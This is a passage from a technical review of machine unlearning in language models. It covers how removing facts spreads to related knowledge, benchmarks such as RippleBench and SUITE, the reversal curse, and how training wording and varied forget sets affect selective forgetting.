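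Protecting a fact against inference means removing other facts too, and some of these may concern other people. To hide that Ron and Ginny are siblings, the minimum cut in the example makes the model forget who Ginny's parents are. To hide who Camila's child is, a developer has to remove either her marriage or the identity of Wyatt's father, though Xavier asked for neither to be removed. On Qwen3.5-27B, DUMIC removed 136 of the 516 supporting facts it found to protect 100 targets. The retention score leaves these facts out, so a model could lose all of them and still score perfectly on retention. Choi and colleagues face the same problem in the forward direction, and acknowledge that it may be debated how many steps beyond a forgotten fact the forgetting should extend.

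The two standards conflict less than they seem to, because they can be applied to different forget sets. If the developer adds the identity of Wyatt's father to the forget set and retrains without either fact, the new model can't supply the premises for the deduction, and the retain-only standard requires the same result as deep unlearning. The disagreement is then about which facts belong in the forget set, and a training objective can't settle that because it depends on whose interests count.

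Even a perfect deep unlearning set protects the target only from someone who relies on the model alone. Cooper and colleagues point out that users can supply missing information in the prompt. If E is what the questioner already knows, the condition should be

$$k \notin \Omega\big((K \setminus U) \cup E,\ R\big)$$

Suppose Wyatt's father is public record. The child fact and the father fact still form a minimal deep unlearning set by Wu and colleagues' definition, but removing them no longer helps, because a questioner who looks up the father only has to ask the model about Camila's husband. The developer would have to remove the marriage instead. If the marriage is public too, the questioner can work out the answer whatever the developer removes from the model.

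## When does unlearning erase more than it was meant to?

Over-forgetting is the loss of facts that nobody meant to remove. If a developer makes a model forget who Ginny Weasley's parents are so that nobody can deduce who her brother is, that loss is deliberate, so it doesn't count. Over-forgetting tends to be worst for facts close to the target, which can mean facts about a similar subject, phrased in a similar way, or containing the same word.

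Maini and colleagues saw an early version of the pattern in TOFU. As a model forgot some of the invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors suffered first, then those about real authors, and those about general facts suffered least. The damage seems to fade with distance, but TOFU can't show which kind of closeness caused it, because the invented authors resemble one another in wording and training as well as in subject.

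### How far the damage travels

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measures how the damage from unlearning varies with a subject's distance from the unlearned material. Claude Sonnet 4 named the topic of each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, which gave 584 topics. A search program then ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic. Claude extracted a few facts from every article and wrote five multiple-choice questions, for 352,961 different questions in all.

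Let U(θ, c′) be the accuracy of model θ on questions about topic c′, with θ for the original model and θ′ for the unlearned one. For a target topic c and a measure of distance d, the *ripple effect* at distance x is

$$R(x) = E_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\left[\,U(\theta,c') - U(\theta',c')\,\right]$$

If R is 0.10 at some distance, the model has lost ten percentage points of accuracy on topics that far from the target. Distance can be an article's rank in the search results or its similarity score. These are some of the neighbors of the topic "Influenza B virus":

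| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10 to 50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50 to 100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100 to 250 | Virus-like particle |
| 250 to 500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Over 500 | Berkeley DB, British Library cyberattack |

A neighbor's rank is only a rough guide to how close it is to the subject. Wikipedia has hundreds of articles about influenza but few about the Hadza people of Tanzania, so the 50th-ranked neighbor of the Hadza is much further from its subject than the 50th-ranked neighbor of influenza. Words with several meanings also cause errors, such as ranking a music album called Agent Orange as the closest neighbor of the herbicide. When crowd workers picked the closer of two topics, they agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 percent of the time if one topic was very close and the other distant, but did no better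 than chance if both were distant.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. All eight lost the most accuracy near the target, and the losses shrank with distance. Beyond that, the methods differed:

| Method | What it does | Pattern of damage |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent with retain training | Steep loss that persists at every distance |
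| TAR | Trains against simulated attempts to restore the knowledge | Steep loss that persists at every distance |
| ELM | Imitates a model that doesn't know the subject | Accuracy recovers smoothly with distance |
| RR | Redirects activations on forget texts to unrelated directions | Close to the original model at far distances |
| PB&J | Removes activation directions linked to the target | Close to the original model at far distances |
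| RMU | Pushes activations on forget texts toward a random direction | Accuracy keeps falling as training continues |

The other two methods, RepNoise and a version of RMU with adversarial training, followed the general pattern. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight methods lose noticeable accuracy even far from the target, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of RR and PB&J.

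The damage also depends on how long training runs. ELM's accuracy dropped sharply early on and then partly recovered, so stopping early would leave more damage than continuing. With RMU, continuing would leave more damage.

The curves are less exact than they look. The benchmark's 584 topics all come from one field, so their neighborhoods overlap, and each question appears in the data nearly eight times on average, often at different distances. An article at rank 400 for influenza may be at rank 5 for another target, so some of the apparent damage at far distances may be damage close to a different target.

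The answer key is also unbalanced, with C correct for 44 percent of the questions and D for 8 percent. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons, because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change a model's preference among the letters, and Fan and colleagues found that RMU changed the order in which a model ranked them. A model that always chose C would score 36 percentage points higher than one that always chose D.

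The curve's shape seems to depend mostly on the unlearning method. ELM's curve was nearly identical across four model families of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Rinberg and colleagues report the same for RMU, but they list RMU runs on only two of those families.

They also found that unlearning lowered accuracy much more on the WMDP questions than on questions about the closest neighboring topics. They interpret this as evidence that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts in place. One problem with this explanation is that WMDP's design keeps its questions out of unlearning training, so the models had no opportunity to learn their wording.

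The two sets of questions also differ in origin, since people wrote WMDP to test hazardous knowledge, while Claude wrote the neighboring questions from encyclopedia articles. Crowd workers found the generated questions equally difficult at every distance but did not compare them with WMDP's. The gap also shrinks when similarity scores are used instead of ranks.

Some of the drop in accuracy could be what a developer wants. An article on *Bacillus anthracis* contains much ordinary microbiology. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of the questions about it correctly before unlearning and 60 percent afterward. That second score is too high for questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon, and too low for questions about textbook microbiology. The same article can produce both kinds of question, and RippleBench doesn't label which is which.

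### Similar subject, similar sentence, same word

SUITE does have such labels. To test the effect of an older kind of training data, Peleg and colleagues built a narrow training set that imitates Singh and colleagues' Lesser-Known Facts. It has direct questions about the Challenger disaster and 125 retain questions from tiers 1 to 5, on topics such as the Columbia and Chernobyl disasters. They unlearned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on this set, then tested it with the full SUITE questions. The table gives percentages, and the first column should be low while the others should stay close to the top row.

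| Model | Target facts revealed | The shuttle itself | Same sentence form | Shared word | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 44 | 36 | 70 | 36 | 48 | 86 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 0 | 6 | 42 | 14 | 19 | 64 |
| NPO | 96 | 16 | 26 | 58 | 21 | 38 | 85 |
| PDU | 92 | 12 | 20 | 64 | 24 | 34 | 87 |
| RMU | 100 | 0 | 34 | 56 | 38 | 45 | 84 |
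| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 24 | 64 | 36 | 43 | 88 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 36 | 70 | 32 | 43 | 87 |

Spread by meaning was worst for facts about the Challenger shuttle that have nothing to do with the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. The original model got 11 of these 25 questions right, and no unlearned model got more than four. Even the model unlearned with JensUn++, the method the paper proposes, replied that it could not verify when Challenger first flew. This behavior is reasonable given the training data, because every training question about Challenger was one to forget and nothing in the retain set indicated that the model should keep anything about the shuttle.

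Unlearning can also affect questions that have the same sentence form as the targeted ones, such as the question about Usain Bolt's 100 meters. GradDiff cut accuracy on these same-form questions from 36 to 6 percent. Much of that drop is general damage, since GradDiff also lost accuracy on everything else, but the sentence form seems to have added to it. GradDiff kept 17 percent of its original score on the same-form questions and 39 percent on tiers 6 to 15. The corresponding figures were 56 and 71 percent for PDU, 67 and 91 for JensUn, and 72 and 80 for NPO. RMU kept about 94 percent on both, so sentence form did not affect it.

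The RMU model reacted to the word "Challenger" even in harmless questions. Peleg and colleagues asked it ten such questions, on topics such as the Dodge Challenger and the ocean's Challenger Deep, and it answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote the word in lowercase, the answers became readable, though often wrong. The model did correctly name Dodge as the maker of the "challenger". JensUn's answers included "No" for six of the ten capitalized questions and two of the lowercase ones. NPO rarely produced gibberish, but it twice brought up the shuttle disaster in answers to unrelated questions.

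The word filter explains how RMU could remove too little and too much at the same time. A direct question about the disaster contains "Challenger", so the model fails to answer it. Indirect questions leave the name out, and adding them to the test raised the share of facts revealed from 4 to 80 percent. In a reverse question, "Challenger" is the answer and isn't in the prompt. A question about the shuttle's first flight does contain the name, so the model lost a fact it should have kept. A developer who tested only direct questions and general knowledge would think the unlearning had succeeded without doing harm.

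### When the prompt supplies the fact

A model that has unlearned a fact should still be able to use it when the prompt contains it. Suppose a model has unlearned how long Challenger's last flight lasted, and a user asks it to summarize an article that gives the figure. If the model can't read the figure from the article, it has over-forgotten by the retain-only standard, because a model that had never seen the figure would copy it.

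SUITE's question about the first repeated letter in "Challenger" comes close to testing whether unlearning harms a model's ability to read its prompt, because the word is in the prompt. The original model correctly answered L. After unlearning on the narrow data, the RMU model repeated "Answer", the JensUn model answered that no letter appears twice, and the NPO model chose C. Only the JensUn++ model still answered L. This is weak evidence about reading in general, because it is a single question and language models process words in pieces, relying partly on memorized spellings of those pieces.

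SUITE has no retain category in which the prompt states the target fact and the question asks for it. This matters most for methods that train a model to refuse. JensUn++ trains the model to refuse immediately in half of its forget examples. In the other half, the response already contains the beginning of the true answer, and the model has to break off and refuse. Peleg and colleagues found that leaving out this second kind of example raised the share of Challenger facts revealed from 0 to 48 percent. But a model that has learned not to continue "73" with "seconds" may also refuse to repeat the figure from an article in the prompt.

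An easy test would be to put a short passage before each forget question and change the key figure in it. For example, the passage could say that Challenger broke apart after 41 seconds, when the true figure is 73. If the model answers 41, it can still use information in its prompt. If it answers 73, it retains the original fact. If it refuses, it has lost the ability to use the information even when given it, as well as the memory of it. A developer who wants the model to refuse even then, for example because the subject is a dangerous pathogen, would count the refusal as a success.

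### Why some knowledge suffers more

Gradient alignment explains how one training step on a forget example affects a retain example, but not why some knowledge overlaps more than other knowledge inside a model. Researchers call this overlap *entanglement* and have long suspected that it makes unlearning more destructive. Earlier tests changed the data or the unlearning method, which could have affected the damage in ways unrelated to entanglement.

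In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia articles. In every layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. During a special phase of training, biology articles updated only the parameters in this group. For a random tenth of the other articles, the group was switched off so that the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

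The special phase took up the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training. The longer it lasted, the further the model's internal representations of biology were from those of other subjects, by three measures. Most of the separation came between 40 and 60 percent.

Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology in all six models with three methods. They compared the models at the point where loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of each correct token had fallen by about a third. With RMU and with WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent with retain training, the loss on retained text rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. With WDR, which trains on the retain set while pushing all the parameters away from their starting values, it rose about 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. WDR's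 objective doesn't use the biology texts, which may be why the separation helped it less.

The order of the models wasn't perfect, since with RMU the model that had the special phase for 20 percent of training did about as well as the most separated ones. The unlearning methods never trained on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry. In those subjects, WGA again did about four times less damage in the separated models, WDR showed a weaker trend in the same direction, and RMU showed no clear order.

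This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes damage, but the special training was originally designed to concentrate a subject in a few known parameters, so it also changed where the model stores biology. Wybitul and colleagues accept that they can't change entanglement alone. They also measured how well the models predicted text rather than whether they answered questions, and their models were much smaller than those in the other studies.

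People's sense of which facts are related can be a poor guide to which ones a model will forget together. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn some of the personal details, such as email addresses, in the Enron corpus of about 500,000 emails from employees of the bankrupt energy company. They then measured how far the probability of the other details fell. The drop was almost uncorrelated with who had emailed whom (−0.04). It was more correlated with the similarity of the model's internal representations (0.36), and most with the inner product of gradients (0.73).

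The last figure is less surprising than it looks, because the inner product predicts how much one small step of gradient ascent lowers another answer's log probability. Chen and colleagues measured that drop after many steps, so the correlation mainly shows that the prediction still holds fairly well. The near-zero figure for social ties is more informative. It may be so low because two addresses at the same company end the same way whether or not their owners ever wrote to each other.

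The spread was welcome in this setting because the researchers assumed that a developer can find only some of the private data and wants the model to forget the rest too. It would be harmful if it also erased a company's public contact details, and a retain set based on who knows whom would not prevent that.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked a related question: do well-connected facts survive unlearning more often? They built two networks of names, one from the Harry Potter books and one from Wikipedia articles on US senators, and linked names that the text mentions together. Each prompt x then got a score based on the names in it:

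$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here freq(n) is how often the prompt uses the name n, and hops(n) is the number of links from n to the nearest central figure. A prompt that names Harry and a character two links away once each scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, four models answered higher-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with Who's Harry Potter, the correlation shrank to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing outputs on the retain set, it became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and domain. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly.

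One experiment tested whether the number of people or things named in a prompt affects recall, by rewriting prompts to name more or fewer while keeping the question the same. Naming more raised recall from 11 to 69 percent after unlearning with Who's Harry Potter but lowered it from 13 to 4 percent after gradient ascent. However, the rewriting also changes how much help the prompt gives. Replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill makes a question easier, which could account for the rise. A simpler explanation also fits the fall after gradient ascent: the model may have learned to suppress its answers when names from the forget set appear, as RMU did with "Challenger", and a prompt with more names would then trigger more suppression.

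All the questions in this study were about the subject to be forgotten, so it provides only indirect evidence about over-forgetting. If the parameter-sharing explanation is right, gradient ascent should also do the most damage to retained facts that the training text often mentions alongside the target. A statistical model predicted fairly well which prompts would still get correct answers, but it used the unlearning method, the language model's size and the question style as well as the prompt scores, and it carried over only partly from one domain to the other.

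### What the retain set can protect

If a model over-forgets because the training data don't show where forgetting should stop, better retain data should help. Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster again, this time with SUITE's own training set. Its forget set adds reverse questions, and its retain set now includes questions about the shuttle itself, look-alike questions and general knowledge. The table gives average accuracy on all the retain test questions. The original model scored 51.1 percent on them.

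| Method | Narrow training data | SUITE training data |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Five of the six methods did less damage with the broader data, and GradDiff improved by far the most. But its gain can't all be due to the data, because the researchers tuned each method separately for each training set. GradDiff's learning rate was ten times as high on the narrow data as on the SUITE data, and a higher rate erases more of everything. The learning rates for the other methods differed much less, and those methods improved by 3 to 7 points, except for NPO, which did slightly more damage with the broader data.

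The broader set's effect is also hard to attribute to any one kind of retain question. When Peleg and colleagues left the same-form questions out of JensUn++'s training, average retain accuracy fell from 50.5 to 48.5 percent. Leaving out the general-knowledge questions lowered it by half a point, and leaving out the shared-word questions lowered it by one point. Accuracy on the shared-word questions rose from 62 to 68 percent without any training on them. The researchers point out that the shuttle questions also contain the word "Challenger" and may have the same effect. They kept the shuttle questions in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model depended on them.

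They also paired each retain question with a forget question in the same format. For example, the question about Usain Bolt's time is paired with the one about Challenger's 73 seconds. Because the two questions have the same form but opposite targets, the model can't do well on both by reacting to the form. Without pairing, models unlearned with GradDiff revealed 40 percent of the target facts instead of 4, and those unlearned with PDU revealed 72 percent instead of 36. But retain accuracy was slightly higher without pairing for GradDiff, NPO and PDU, and lower only for JensUn and JensUn++. Pairing therefore mostly improved forgetting, although it was meant to improve retention.

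Tests of retained knowledge can hide the damage. In the older dataset, the test questions are rewordings of the retain questions the model trained on. On those questions, NPO with the narrow data raised accuracy from 27.7 to 76.5 percent, but on new questions from the same five tiers, accuracy fell from 36 to 21 percent. The model had memorized the retain answers while losing knowledge of the subjects they came from.

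Even good retain data leave a gap next to the target. Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four SUITE topics one after another with the broader data. The nearest tier covers facts the model should keep about the same shuttle or person, and the training data leave out tiers 11 to 15.

| Model | Nearest tier | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
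| GradDiff | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| PDU | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| JensUn | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

Every method lost the most on the nearest tier, although the model had trained on questions from it. Further out, damage didn't always fade with distance. GradDiff lost about 5 points on tiers 1 to 10 but 10 points on the more distant tiers 11 to 15, probably because its retain training protected the subjects it included better than the ones it left out. The MMLU scores didn't reveal this damage, since they stayed within a point of the original. When asked which friend went with Steve Jobs to India in 1974, a question unrelated to his illness, the GradDiff model repeated the word "space" until it reached the output limit.

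## Does the way a fact was learned affect how widely it can be forgotten?

A model may have learned a fact from one sentence or from thousands. Experiments from 2023 showed that such differences affect which questions the model can answer later, so they may also affect which answers unlearning removes.

### What one wording teaches

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?". They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

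| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

A model that had read one biography per person could recite it almost perfectly but couldn't answer questions about it. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple probes to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in the text. With one biography per person, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2 percent until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100. With five reworded, shuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict all six facts as soon as the model had read the person's name. In effect, the first model had learned that someone with this birth date, university and subject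 works at Meta, while the second had learned that Anya works at Meta, so it could answer a question that gave only her name.

Two of their other results suggest that real models are less brittle. A model trained from the start on a mix of biographies and questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Accuracy on people with one biography also rose when the training data included varied biographies of other people, whom the researchers call celebrities. Commercial models are trained on text about many celebrities, so they may be able to answer questions about a fact that appeared only once in their training data.

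### The reversal curse

A model trained on many paraphrases of a fact may still fail to recall it in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and the description in the same order. The model named the right person 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name.

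Real facts seem to show the same effect. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. This evidence is more tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text stated these facts in each order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare.

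Later work suggested that the reversal curse is avoidable. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traced it partly to the training objective. On one reversal test, Llama scored zero and GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in text, scored about 80 percent. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reproduced the failure with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The same model answered nearly all the reversed questions when the whole training set was in its prompt. It did about as well after fine-tuning on a training set expanded with rephrasings, reversals and other inferences written by a language model.

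Lampinen and colleagues also built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names. Ordinary fine-tuning on these facts did better than chance on reversed questions. The researchers suggest that related facts gave the model another way to find the answer. For example, a model that has read that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, may connect eagles back to birds. A fact from pretraining is usually related to many others, so a model may recall it more easily from unexpected questions than it would an isolated invented fact.

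### Two opposite predictions

These findings may also apply to unlearning. If a model stores a fact separately for each kind of question, unlearning it through one kind should leave the others intact. The multilingual experiments fit this prediction, since models that had learned facts in six languages kept most of their access to them after unlearning in one. The reversal curse likewise suggests that unlearning "A is B" would leave "B is A" in place.

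However, Allen-Zhu and Li's probes also support the opposite prediction, that a fact learned in many wordings is easier to forget widely. Training on varied biographies led the model to connect each fact to the person's name, which appears in nearly every question about the person. Unlearning that breaks this connection should remove the fact from the model's answers to all those questions, however they are worded.

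Unlearning can affect many other facts even in a model that generalizes little from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has to build a connection before the model can answer a new question, and if it fails to generalize, the model's other answers stay much as they were. Gradient ascent starts with connections that already exist and can break many that it did not target, as the damage to unrelated facts has shown.

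### The same facts in one wording or three

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this by teaching models the same facts through different texts. They extended two existing datasets, using GPT-4o to write several paraphrases of every fact. Eval-DU+ uses ordinary sentences to state 862 facts about the 100 invented relatives from the deep unlearning test. TOFU+ uses question-answer pairs about the 200 invented authors.

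The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B on one or three wordings of each fact, choosing the number separately for the facts to forget and the facts to keep. They then used GA or the task vector method to unlearn 100 of the family facts or 40 of the facts about authors. The forget set expressed each fact in one or three wordings new to the model, and the test used yet another wording.

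Let U be the average probability of the right answers about the facts to forget and R the same for the facts to keep, with U₀ and R₀ for their values before unlearning. As unlearning gets stronger, both fall toward zero. The score is the area under the curve that plots one against the other:

$$A = \int_0^1 \frac{R}{R_0}\; d\!\left(\frac{U}{U_0}\right)$$

If the model forgets both kinds of fact at the same rate, the two ratios are always equal and A is 0.5. If it forgets none of the facts it should keep until it has forgotten all the others, A is 1. The table gives averages over the two unlearning methods and the two kinds of forget set.

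| How the model learned the facts | Llama-2, family | Gemma-2, family | Llama-2, authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings for facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| One wording for facts to forget, three for the rest | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Facts that the model had learned in three wordings were harder to remove selectively when it had learned everything else in one. Selective removal was easier when the facts to be removed had one wording and everything else had three. When every fact had three wordings, scores were 0.01 to 0.05 higher than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on paraphrases leads a model to organize its knowledge in a way that makes later removal cleaner.

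The improvement is small, and part of it comes from how the score treats the starting point. On new wordings of the family facts, Llama-2 gave the right answer a probability of 0.47 after learning from one wording and 0.68 after learning from three. By the time unlearning had reduced the probability for the facts to forget to 0.10, the average for the facts to keep had fallen to 0.17 and 0.19 respectively. Both models had lost most of what they should have kept, and the initial difference between them had nearly disappeared.

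The comparison also mixes variety with repetition, because a fact with three wordings appears three times as often in the training data. A control that repeats a single wording three times as often would separate the two. Without it, the second row of the table could reflect only that a model forgets more slowly what it has seen more often.

An earlier version of the paper (2025) reported that three wordings did as well as or better than one in 44 of 48 comparisons (24 experiments, each scored in two ways). On Llama-3-8B, one wording did better on three of the six scores of the kind defined above. The 2026 version replaces Llama-3-8B with Qwen3-4B, and its results mostly follow the pattern in the table.

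The earlier version also comes closest to testing the simplest form of the analogy, because some of its runs unlearned the exact sentence from which the model had learned the fact. For models that had learned each fact in one wording, GA on that sentence gave scores on new wordings of 0.59, 0.55 and 0.52 for the family facts on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-2. GA on a single new sentence gave 0.62, 0.60 and 0.57. Unlearning the original sentence worked slightly less well for other wordings, as expected if part of the effect was limited to that sentence. For the invented authors, unlearning the original wording gave the higher score, 0.65 compared with 0.59 for the new one.

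These scores combine how well forgetting carries over to a new wording with how much else the model loses, so they don't directly measure how widely a fact is forgotten. The researchers didn't test other formats or reversed questions. The results show that the training text affects how selectively a model can forget a fact, but they provide much less evidence about whether the forgetting would hold across many ways of asking.

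### Facts inside longer texts

Real documents rarely state one fact at a time. Wu and colleagues therefore also taught models the same facts in paragraphs, each of which summarized everything about one person, in three versions. In some runs they then unlearned facts scattered across many people, and in others every fact about a few chosen people. A further set of paragraphs gave each fact its own sentence. These are the scores, averaged as before:

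| Training text and facts to forget | Llama-2, family | Gemma-2, family | Llama-2, authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per text, scattered facts | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Paragraphs, scattered facts | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Paragraphs, all facts about chosen people | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Paragraphs with one sentence per fact, scattered facts | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |

For scattered facts in ordinary paragraphs, the scores are close to 0.5, so unlearning removed the rest of the person's biography about as fast as the target. Weaker learning doesn't explain this, because before unlearning, Llama-2 gave right answers about the family facts almost the same probability whether it had learned them from paragraphs (0.46) or single sentences (0.47).

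Wu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Allen-Zhu and Li's probes. If a model learns a person's facts from several versions of one paragraph, it becomes able to recall all of them from the name alone. An unlearning method that disrupts this link between the name and the facts would then damage the whole biography. This would also explain why unlearning everything about a person works better, since damage to the whole biography is then intended. The explanation implies a trade-off, because the link that could help forgetting spread to new questions about one fact would also spread it to the person's other facts.

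Giving each fact its own sentence may also have helped because the forget set and the test used single sentences too, so the training text resembled them more closely than an ordinary paragraph did. The improvement was smaller on Qwen3-4B, where the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.58.

Wu and colleagues recommend that developers paraphrase their training data and keep separate any facts that someone may later want removed. This is feasible when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, but much less so when the training text comes from the open web.

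### What invented facts can show about real ones

TOFU teaches each fact about its fictional authors in a single question-answer pair. After this training, Llama-2 gave the right answers a probability of 0.99 in the original wording and 0.12 in a new one, partly because the new version rewords the answer as well as the question. Even so, a model that could barely produce an answer in other words before unlearning will seem to have forgotten it widely afterward.

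For facts from pretraining, the error could be in either direction. A celebrity's biography appears in far more wordings than most of the facts around it, which resembles the condition that made unlearning hardest. A private person's address may appear once, among subjects that appear thousands of times in the training data, which resembles the easier condition. But these experiments compared one wording with three, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for thousands of wordings. Wu and colleagues leave pretraining to future work because they can't see what public models were trained on, and training their own on a large enough corpus would cost too much.

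*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared knowledge from pretraining with knowledge from fine-tuning in models that handle images as well as text. The researchers paired real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the invented half of each pair by fine-tuning. They ran NPO with identical settings on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly. This supports the worry that invented facts make unlearning look too easy. However, the comparison measures how fast knowledge disappears, not how many ways of asking for it still work. The two kinds of knowledge also differ not only in variety but in age, amount of exposure and connection to other facts.

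Chew and colleagues add a theoretical argument. Let γ be how far the model's score on the target must fall. For knowledge from fine-tuning, a developer can reach that point at no cost by going back to the model as it was before fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, they prove that the score s on other concepts must drop, under certain assumptions:

$$s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

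Here μ, K and ε₀ are constants from the assumptions. The right side is positive only if γ is greater than 2Kε₀/μ, so the result guarantees damage only when the model has to forget enough. The first half of the argument also applies less well to TOFU than it seems to, because going back to the earlier model would remove all the invented authors, both those in the forget set and those the model is supposed to keep.

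## Does a more varied forget set widen the forgetting?

Developers can seldom change how a model learned a fact, but they can choose which texts it unlearns. Forgetting tends not to extend far beyond those texts, so researchers have tried to widen it by writing more varied ones.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Christa McAuliffe, the teacher who died aboard Challenger, taught at Concord High School. The forget set starts with one question, "At which school did Christa McAuliffe teach?", and the developer can add to it in several ways.

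| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Where did Christa McAuliffe work as a teacher before she joined the crew? |
| Another format | Christa McAuliffe taught at ___ High School. |
| Reverse question | Which member of Challenger's last crew taught at Concord High School? |
| Question drawn from a document | A language model reads a newspaper profile of her and writes: "How many teachers applied for her place on the shuttle?" |
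| Text elicited from the model itself | The developer asks the model to describe McAuliffe's life and adds its answer, which names the school, to the forget set. |

Paraphrases, new formats and reverse questions cover facts the developer has already listed. Documents and the model's own answers can also supply facts that nobody had listed, which matters when the goal is to unlearn a whole subject. Adding translations or supporting facts also widens a forget set, but somewhat reduces the model's fluency or the knowledge it should keep.

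A little algebra shows what to expect from paraphrases. Suppose the gradient for each wording of a question has a part s that all wordings share and a part e that belongs to that wording alone. Suppose also that these separate parts are equally large and perpendicular to s and to one another. Gradient ascent on n wordings follows the average of their gradients, in which the separate parts partly cancel. The share of the forgetting that carries over to a new wording is then

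$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2/n}$$

If the share is 0.2 with one wording, it rises to 0.56 with five, 0.71 with ten and 0.96 with a hundred. In the earlier example of partial alignment, an answer's probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.49 after training on one wording, or to 0.11 after training on ten.

The first few paraphrases bring most of the gain, and repeating the same wording adds nothing. Extra paraphrases also do little for questions whose gradients have little in common with s, which may include reverse questions. Real gradients may not divide this neatly, so the formula suggests the shape of the effect but not its size.

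### The same methods on narrow and broad data

In the most direct test, Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Challenger disaster, once with the narrow training set and once with SUITE's. The narrow set's 400 forget examples are all direct questions, with paraphrases and fill-in-the-blank versions. SUITE's training set has 450 forget examples, 75 of them reverse questions, and a broader retain set. Neither training set contains indirect questions.

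The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that the model revealed, after training on the narrow data and then after training on SUITE. The second column counts facts the model revealed in answer to either a direct or an indirect question.

| Model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| GradDiff | 0 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 16 → 4 |
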